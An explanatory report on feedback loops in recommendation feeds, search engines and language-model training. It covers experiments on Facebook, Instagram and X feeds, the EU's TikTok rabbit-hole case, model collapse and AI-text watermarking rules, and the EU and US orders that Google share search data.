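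A company with little performative power can do no better than learn from its data, while one with a lot can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or sell. In the model Hardt and colleagues analyse, personalisation increases this power and competition reduces it. A regulator can estimate performative power from an experiment that changes the display and counts what people do, without defining a market or reading any code.

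*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports such an experiment on search pages. For five months from September 2023, a browser extension randomly rearranged search results for 85 volunteers, who made about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. Swapping the top two results reduced the original first result's share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent, and swapping the first and third reduced it to about 16 percent. On searches that normally bring up a shopping box, moving the first result down one place while also adding advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66 percent.

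In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks. A company that ranked results by raw click counts would therefore tend to keep almost any order it started with, which would be path dependence, although engineers can correct click data for position. Google's own order also seems to reflect relevance to some extent, since its first choice drew more clicks in the top place than the other results did there. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had approached themselves, but in its Google Shopping case the Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks from a two-place drop. The experiment measured an immediate effect, not whether such effects add up or wear off when a feed repeats them for years.

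### What happened when researchers changed the feed

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The users who were moved spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Over three months, their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

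Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but lowered the rank of posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. Among 23,377 users, the share of such posts fell from 54 to 36 percent for three months. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. The results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ), and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. Users also interacted at a higher rate with the like-minded posts that remained, which suggests that the feed partly reflected their tastes.

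These results make it hard to argue that a few months of a different feed would calm American politics. They are weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because most participants had already used the algorithm for years. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture effects that build up over years, and that adding like-minded posts might polarise people more than removing them depolarises. The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that such experiments could not detect a change in what people post. If the ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts also reach users with chronological feeds.

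Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted content more narrowly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored each political post for attitudes such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved high-scoring posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds.

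On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with three years or more of change in American attitudes. The first group saw 91 percent fewer such posts and the second only 23 percent more, so adding a post may have a stronger effect than removing one, but the margins of error are wide. Participants' time on X and their rates of sharing did not change measurably. A company could probably demote these posts without losing much engagement, but a feed that learns only from engagement would be unlikely to learn to do so.

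### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of path dependence. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two for about seven weeks, so some participants had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off.

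Switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm off was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected partisanship or hostility between the parties, in line with the 2020 studies.

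No one in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so this does not prove that turning it off fails to undo the effect of turning it on. The "on" result comes from 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, which users have to choose, and the "off" result from 3,759 people who had been using the default. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they accept that unrecorded differences, such as a desire for control, may explain part of it.

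The accounts that people follow provide better evidence. Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers also compared the chronological feeds of participants who had let them record their screens. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. What people see is therefore path dependent, since two users with the same setting today can see different posts because one of them used the algorithm earlier. To find out whether their opinions also persist, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again for half of them, and keep surveying both halves.

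### Chatbots that return users' own views

A chatbot can form a similar loop if developers train it on conversations with its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from users who have become more confident in them. Unlike a personalised feed, which may make users' views diverge, a single model that serves everyone may make them more alike.

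In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 users and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the chatbot, which learns from all the users. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. If the chatbot gives each user's opinion a weight of *λ*<sub>1</sub> and each user gives the chatbot's a weight of *λ*<sub>2</sub>, the group almost surely settles on a wrong value when

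$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. At 0.11, old confidence grows by 21 percent with every round trip, while new measurements add only a constant amount, so errors in the earliest measurements come to dominate. Below the 0.1 threshold, everyone converges on the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge from outside the loop work against lock-in.

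They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, which held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority" that had read all their views. Opinions collapsed towards one end of the scale on all four topics. But these agents followed instructions about how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that people behave this way.

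Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and older GPT models. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages by how closely related the concepts were. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards when the site switched to newer versions of the models, which would fit the hypothesis if those versions had learned from users. When they followed heavy users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version can change how people write for many reasons, so a proper test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without users' conversations.

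### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA does not ban recommender systems that learn from engagement. Its main duties for very large platforms and search engines require them to examine their own services and act on what they find. Under Article 34, they must assess what the DSA calls systemic risks, including how their recommender systems contribute to them, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the algorithm.

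Each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit under Article 37. If the auditors' opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will respond. It later publishes the audit report with its risk assessment. But the auditors mostly examine the work the company chose to do, and there is no agreed way to measure a feed's effect over several years.

Article 38 gives users at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests. This stops past clicks from directly shaping new recommendations, but earlier behaviour can still affect the feed, depending on its design. TikTok's version shows popular videos, so a user's earlier habits mostly stop affecting it. A chronological feed keeps the accounts that the user follows, including any that the algorithm first suggested,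 and the X experiment indicates that this can matter. The option also helps only users who choose it and can keep it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, and rules for handling these requests took effect in October 2025. The article also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to do this. With internal data, researchers could track what the same users saw over several years, which is not possible with 85 volunteers or a seven-week survey. However, Article 40 covers data that a platform already holds and does not require it to run new experiments.

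### The case against TikTok

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one short video after another and adjusts to how the user responds. The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024 and has issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The February findings concerned addictive design. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission objected that endless new content could push people into "autopilot mode" and suggested that TikTok change its design. A company spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Further findings in July concerned the protection of minors.

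The European Commission's November findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describe a feedback loop in which the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission treats this as harmful when the videos concern topics such as sadness, isolation or body image. Loupia (2026), in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that a user who presses "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may still get others on the subject. This balancing signal may therefore be too weak to offset the reinforcing one from the user's interactions.

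The Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess or reduce this risk. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the charge rests on Articles 34 and 35, which also bind other very large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission can compare what TikTok knew with what it did. It does not have to prove that the feed caused a particular person's depression, which would be very difficult. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the company's own risk assessments had already identified some of the problems. Officials said this was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

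The assessments recorded part of the danger, but enforcement was slow. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research, published from 2023 onwards, which found that the feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. TikTok's duties under the DSA began in August 2023, so several yearly assessment cycles had passed before the Commission reached even a preliminary view. Dittmer concludes that Europe needs binding design rules. These would be quicker to enforce, but regulators would have to know which designs work, and companies could comply with the rules while finding other ways to hold attention.

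In mid-November 2026 the case was still at the preliminary stage, and TikTok could examine the evidence and reply. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. That would be about $11 billion if its parent company, ByteDance, earned the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. The Commission moved much faster against a new feature. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching videos. TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU.

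### Can a yearly assessment find a slow effect?

A rabbit hole can form within hours or days, so a company can find one in a yearly assessment by running test accounts and checking what the feed recommends to them. A gradual change in users' health or opinions is harder to find. Suppose a feed worsens some measure of well-being by 0.03 standard deviations a year and the changes add up. An assessor who compares this year with last year will see a difference that looks like noise. Comparing this year with a fixed starting year would show a larger change, but school closures, a recession or a rival app could also explain it. Nearly all the platform's users have had the same feed, leaving few people to compare them with.

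A long-term comparison group would solve much of this problem. The platform could give a random sample of new users a feed without profiling and compare them over several years with similar users of the normal feed. By the usual standards of statistical power, detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,000 people in each group. If the effect reaches 0.12 standard deviations after four years, about 1,100 in each group are enough. The platforms covered by these duties have more than enough users for either sample. Some participants would leave or change their settings, and the company would have to allow that.

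Article 34 lets each company choose how to assess its risks, and a company has little commercial reason to run a study that might show that its main product causes harm. The Commission could seek such a study when it settles a case, since the DSA allows it to make a company's commitments binding. It could also ask the company to keep the documents behind each assessment for longer than the three years that Article 34 requires. Otherwise, a platform may lawfully discard its 2023 evidence before anyone looks for a five-year trend.

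Even a comparison group that lasted ten years would miss some of the effect, because its members would still watch videos made to suit everyone else's feed. To measure the missing part, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language at once and compare what people there begin to produce.

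## AI-generated text in training data and the labelling rules

Language models now learn from text that earlier models wrote, much as a recommendation feed learns from clicks it helped to produce. Developers take much of their training text from the web, where people publish more AI writing every month. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for errors in the AI-detection software. They estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

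Researchers fear that training on AI-generated text could make later models worse, an effect they call model collapse. The EU and China now require AI companies to mark what their systems generate, which could help developers keep AI text out of training data. However, both wrote their rules to prevent deception, and marks are weakest on plain text.

### How rare cases disappear

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a word occurs in one sentence in a hundred, and a model learns from a sample of 100 sentences. The sample has a 37 percent chance of not containing the word. If the word is missing, the model never writes it, and a later model trained only on that model's output cannot learn it. A word that occurs in half of all sentences is almost never lost this way.

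The simplest mathematical example uses a normal curve. Draw 100 samples from the curve and fit a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then draw 100 samples from the fitted curve, fit again and repeat. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fitted variance is on average 1 percent too small:

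$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}\mid\sigma^2_t]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)\sigma^2_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{100}]=0.99^{100}\,\sigma^2_0\approx 0.37\,\sigma^2_0.$$

If the variance falls to 37 percent of its original value and the centre stays in place, the share of draws more than one original standard deviation from the centre drops from 32 to 10 percent. The share more than three original standard deviations away drops from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

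The average understates the usual loss because a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. In the median run, only about 13 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The centre also wanders, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 times that of the original curve. As in the Pólya urn, nothing changes on average across many runs because the wandering exactly offsets the narrowing, but any single run still closes in on a value determined by chance.

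Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed a similar decline in language models in *Nature*. They trained a small model further on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. Later models lost the less likely parts of the original text and began to write nonsense. The decline was much smaller when each generation was also trained on 10 percent of the original text. Early collapse may be hard to notice because, according to *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), a model's writing can stay fluent after its facts start to go wrong.

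### Replacing old data or adding to it

The normal-curve example throws away the old samples in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if developers keep them in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose round after round, and making the new set larger slowed the rise but didn't stop it. The error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

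The same change rescues the normal curve. If every round adds 100 draws to the pool, the new draws make up half of it in the second round and a third in the third. The expected loss of variance is 1 percent in the first round, then a quarter of a percent, then a ninth. However many rounds follow, the share of variance left is on average at least

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{100\,i^2}\right)\approx 0.984.$$

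Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models. The error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if new data replace the old, but stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate. In their image experiment, the error still rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses vanished from the generated faces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories used in their language experiment, so it provides little evidence about how well the variety of human writing survives.

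A model can also stop improving even if its error is bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that this can happen as a training set grows, even if only 0.1 percent of the set is synthetic. A developer may therefore avoid collapse but still gain less than expected from more training data.

### What developers do in practice

Real training is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Developers keep their old collections, and the training sets for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over three generations. But web pages disappear and owners rewrite them, so a company that trained only on the latest copy of the web would be replacing part of its data.

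Developers also generate training text on purpose, often with good results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased text gave no such gain, and training only on AI-written textbooks did worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise reports that mixtures consistently beat purely synthetic text.

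*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. On multiple-choice tests, one of them scored 16 to 17 points higher than two models of the same design trained with equal computing power on Wikipedia text or educational documents. It did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which its source articles did not cover.

Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so these successes don't show what happens over many. They also depend on human text, which the generating model rephrases or draws facts from, and on developers knowing which text is synthetic. Developers don't know where stray AI text on the web came from or whether anyone checked it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that errors and biases could compound as each generation of models learns from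 the last. In a small experiment, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from such contamination. A slow narrowing of what models know seems more likely than sudden failure.

### The advantage of older text

People wrote almost all text from before late 2022, and nobody can make more of it, so a company that stored a lot of it has an early advantage. Old text preserves rare facts and expressions and helps to filter newer text. Myakala and colleagues screen a collection by comparing it with a sample from before generative AI. Visokay and colleagues used old pages to estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human writing.

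For the open web, this advantage is modest. The nonprofit Common Crawl has published free copies of web pages since 2008, so a company founded today can still download pages from 2019. Private collections, such as a publisher's archive or the posts on a social network, are much harder to get. *It's All Training* notes that some site owners now try to keep their pages out of training sets and that copyright concerns have led to removals from public collections. A company that copied the material earlier may still have it.

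Old text doesn't cover recent events, so every developer needs some new text. Developers can find cleaner text by favouring prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6 percent of pages on the best-connected sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected. But the least connected sites include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, which probably hold a good deal of rare knowledge. A developer who drops them to prevent collapse could lose the same rare cases that collapse would remove.

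Several research groups have built shared collections, including the Common Pile and Common Corpus, from openly licensed text. In 2025, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argued for a right to uncontaminated human-generated data. Such a right could open private collections that volunteers cannot reach, but it would have to deal with copyright and the privacy of the people who wrote the text. Federated learning is one way to provide access, because it lets outsiders train a model on a holder's text without receiving a copy.

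### Marking rules in Europe and China

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission says Article 50 addresses risks of deception and manipulation.

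Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Images and sound generally need both signed metadata (a tamper-evident note attached to the file) and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text is exempt, with a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

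China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata that identify the provider. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that is or may be AI-generated. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Visible labels are convenient for filtering training data because developers can read them without a secret key. But publishers can easily delete them, even though the measures forbid malicious removal, and the metadata are lost when somebody copies the text.

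### Do the marks survive editing?

A language model picks each word partly at random from several plausible ones. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that its watermark computes the random numbers for each pick from a secret key and the few words before it, so anyone with the key can check whether the words match those numbers. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes a design that is easier to calculate with, in which the key marks some words as "green" at each step and the model chooses those more often.

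Suppose that half the words in human text are green by chance, compared with 60 percent in marked text. A marked passage of 200 words then has about 120 green words, and roughly three in a thousand human passages of that length have at least as many. A marked passage of 1,000 words has about 600, a count that fewer than one in a billion human passages of that length reach. Suppose that someone then rewrites the marked text and the green share drops to 52 percent. A 1,000-word article now has about 520 green words, which is unremarkable for human writing. But a hundred such articles together have about 52,000 green words in 100,000, far more than human text would have by chance.

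*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) recommends using watermarks to measure how much AI text a medium contains, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. A developer who can't reliably judge a website's individual pages could use the same approach to exclude the whole site from training data or give it less weight.

Combining results across pages cannot recover a mark that is completely gone. Anthropic expects its watermark to partly survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and *DAMAGE* reports that tools for disguising AI text remove watermarks reliably. The signal is also weaker in computer code and factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose from. The EU code calls for marks that withstand paraphrasing and translation, but only as far as technically feasible. People who run a model on their own computers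 may produce unmarked text. Most of the AI text already on the web dates from before the marking duty began, so it will stay unmarked.

### Do developers filter with them?

Neither set of rules requires developers to keep marked text out of training data, and there is no good public evidence that developers use the marks to do so. GPTZero's *How independent AI detection can prevent model collapse* reports growing demand from AI companies that want to label and clean their training data. But GPTZero sells a detector, and its claim is about software that looks for typical AI phrasing and doesn't need a watermark.

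In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), a detector estimated how likely each training text was to be human-written, and selecting texts by that estimate prevented collapse in the experiments. But detectors' performance varies widely between languages. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15 percent of the AI text in the non-English part of a multilingual benchmark. Filtering too strictly also throws away human text.

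Watermarks could make filtering more accurate, but they favour the company that holds the key. Anthropic's key identifies only text from Claude. A company can therefore recognise its own models' text more easily than a rival's, and the company whose models produce the most text gains the most. The code asks signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal that points to the right detector. Developers would also need detectors to return a score, so that they can decide how much uncertainty to accept when filtering. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reported that Google's detectors gave outsiders only a yes-or-no answer.

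Access may be a bigger obstacle. Signatories may limit their plain-text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, and the code's examples of such experts include journalists, researchers and regulators but not AI developers. The list is open-ended, so a developer could still request access. The European Commission says its AI Office will review the code at least every two years. The office could use a review to add developers to the list and let them check text in bulk.

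## Google's search data and the orders to share it

Search engines learn from their users much as recommendation feeds do. When someone searches for "jaguar" and clicks on a page about cars, the engine gains a little evidence about what people mean by the word. A search engine with more users collects more queries and clicks, uses them to improve its results, and so keeps its users and attracts others. Regulators worry mainly about the gap this loop opens between companies. In its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers named after Google's parent company, the European Commission says the loop reinforces Google's position in Europe, where it has held more than 90 percent of the market for decades.

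An American court and the European Commission have both ordered Google to share some of its search data. The court entered its final judgment in December 2025, and the Commission adopted a detailed decision on 16 July 2026. Google has appealed against both. Both orders are based on the premise that a lack of data is a major obstacle for Google's rivals. A field experiment in the United States suggests that default settings and habit matter more, although its estimate of the data's value is less certain than its other results.

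### Why rare searches matter most

Any search engine can learn what people want when they type a common query such as "weather". If people across the whole market type a query a million times a year, even an engine with 0.1 percent of the market receives it about a thousand times. But if they type it only 20 times a year, an engine with 90 percent of the market receives it about 18 times and can compare which results people clicked. An engine with 5 percent, roughly the worldwide share of Microsoft's Bing, has a 64 percent chance of receiving it at least once, and an engine with 0.1 percent has a 2 percent chance.

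According to the trade publication PPC Land's account of the Commission's reasoning, 80 to 90 percent of the different queries Google receives worldwide over 13 months come from only one user each. An engine can still learn from these queries, because similar queries help it recognise misspellings and work out what people mean. A rival can also use Google's data to find pages that people visit but that its own index lacks. Many large websites admit only a few crawlers, the programs that copy pages for an index, but nearly all admit Google's.

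The Commission thinks the advantage now extends to AI chatbots. To answer a question about recent events, a chatbot usually searches the web and bases its answer on the pages it finds, a step known as grounding. According to the Commission, Google's chatbots are better at finding web content than ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral's Vibe because they benefit from Google Search data. If so, Google's early advantage in search is helping it gain an advantage in chatbots.

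### Google's first offer

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share four kinds of data with rival engines: what users typed, which results they saw, how the engine ranked those results and what users clicked. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the gatekeeper must anonymise personal data. The duty has applied to Google since March 2024, and Google opened a licensing programme the day before it took effect. PPC Land reports that the programme had one licensee by the time of the Commission's decision, and that the licensee had bought only a small sample.

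The main problem was a privacy rule that removed rare queries. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly that text in the past 13 months. Together with a second threshold for results, this removed between 90 and 100 percent of distinct queries but only 30 to 40 percent of all searches. For example, 1,000 searches might include 650 for ten popular queries and 350 for different queries typed once each. The rule would delete 350 of the 360 distinct queries, or 97 percent, but keep 65 percent of the searches. A rival would mostly receive common queries, which it could already learn from its own users.

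The July 2026 decision changes almost every term of that offer.

| | Google's programme from 2024 | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the query text | 30 signed-in users typed the identical text | More than 50 signed-in users typed each word or other element |
| Unique queries removed | 90 to 100% | 10 to 20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Daily records of single searches |
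| Age on delivery | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Longest access per recipient | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
| AI chatbots with search | Excluded | Eligible |

### How the new anonymisation works

Google first removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that point to a user. Software then picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and bank details in the text of each query, and splits the rest into single words. The query stays in the dataset if more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area (EEA) have typed each of these elements over 13 months and the query is not unusually long. Google's rule would have removed the search "vegan bakery near Ghent station open Monday", but this check would probably keep it because each word is common, even if only one person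 has ever typed the whole phrase.

The next threshold is 1,000 users and applies to location, device type and language. These users can have searched for different things, so the threshold is less strict than it looks beside Google's threshold of 30. For example, if at least 1,000 signed-in users in the Ghent region searched for anything in Dutch on a phone that day, the record keeps all three details. If fewer did, Google replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. The Commission expects 95 percent of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

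Google may link up to three consecutive queries by one user so that rivals can see how people reword a search. It does not share longer search histories, and rivals receive the records in random order.

Recipients also learn where each result appeared on the page, how long users looked at it and whether they came back after clicking. Knowing the position lets a rival correct for the extra clicks that top positions attract, an effect measured in the experiment with rearranged search pages.

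Google must show that an advertisement appeared and how users reacted to it, but it removes the advertiser's web address. PPC Land cites the Commission's example of "odm", an abbreviation that can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. If 70 percent of users click a hockey advertisement, 10 percent an ordinary hockey link and 20 percent a link about manufacturers, a rival that sees only the ordinary links would conclude that most people want manufacturers. With the address removed, the rival can see that 70 percent clicked an advertisement but still cannot tell that it was about hockey.

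### Who gets the data, and for how long

An applicant must offer a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated in the EU for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google may reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security or data protection risk. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and fall outside the law. The Commission answered that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages just as a traditional search engine does.

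Recipients may use the data only to improve search, which includes the part of a chatbot that finds web pages. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, for advertising or to serve answers to users directly from the dataset. They must keep it separate from their other data and delete it after 13 months. An independent auditor checks each recipient before it gets access, again within six months and then every year. Auditors may struggle to tell whether a company used the data to improve a chatbot's search or the rest of the chatbot, because it can adjust both in the same round of training.

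The seven-day delay makes the data less useful for breaking news. The delay and the five-year limit are meant to push recipients to develop their own technology. Each recipient's five years begin when it first gets access, while Google's duty lasts as long as its search engine remains designated under the Act. A recipient therefore has five years to attract enough users of its own to keep learning without Google's data. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision earlier if the facts change.

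One large gap is Gemini, Google's chatbot. The Commission regards it as a way into Google Search but has left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. Google must share data from the AI summaries on its results pages and from AI Mode, its conversational form of search, though only the first query of each AI Mode session. If people move their searches to Gemini in the meantime, the shared data will cover a shrinking part of what Google learns.

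### The American remedy

The American order followed Judge Amit Mehta's ruling in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying device makers such as Apple to make it the default (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution contracts for six years but let Google keep paying for default placement, because he thought ending the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them.

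He also ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some data from its search index and on users' behaviour, and to supply them with ready-made search results and advertisements, a practice known as syndication. According to a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, a remedy must deny a company the fruits of its violation, and Mehta counted the scale that Google gained through its illegal conduct among them. The European duty follows from Google's designation as a gatekeeper, so it requires no finding of illegal conduct.

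The final judgment dates from 5 December 2025, according to a brief by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2026), which urged the court not to suspend it. Google appealed in January 2026, and in its opening brief it challenges both the finding of monopoly and the remedies. Google also asked Mehta to put data sharing and syndication on hold. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he refused in May because both were still months away, but left Google free to ask again.

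The government has appealed too. It asked the appeals court to overturn the decision allowing Google to pay for default placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports state enforcers' argument that without a ban on these payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Both sides asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026.

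### Defaults, habit and click data

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested several explanations for Google's lead. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users in the United States and recorded their searches with a browser extension. At the start of the study, 96 percent used Google for most of their searches.

One group had to choose a default search engine and received help in setting it. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in this group chose Bing. The researchers offered most members of another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users who got this offer, 58 percent switched, and a third of these stayed with Bing when the payment ended and they had to choose again. Many said it was better than they had expected. Google users seem to prefer Google partly because they have never properly tried Bing.

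Another group could earn $10 by changing their default to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back afterwards. About four in five accepted, and two months later Bing still had a 46 percent share among them. Of those who kept using it, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users are persistently inattentive in this way.

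The researchers then used these results to build a model of the American desktop market and simulated several policies. A choice screen would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points, but users would lose the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many would be stuck with an engine they like much less. If browsers started with Bing as the default and offered a choice screen later, Google would lose 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

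For the value of data, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's own logs. They followed queries that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked on a result as data accumulated. The click-through rate rose with the logarithm of the number of queries:

$$C(n)=a+b\ln n,\qquad C(kn)-C(n)=b\ln k.$$

Here *C* is the click-through rate, *n* is the amount of data, and *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying the data by *k* adds the same amount to *C* however much data the engine already had. On this curve, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. If Google had 16 times as much data as Bing, for example, Bing's data would double four times, and each doubling would add about a third of a percentage point. Each further third of a point would require doubling the data again, so the leader gains less and less from the loop.

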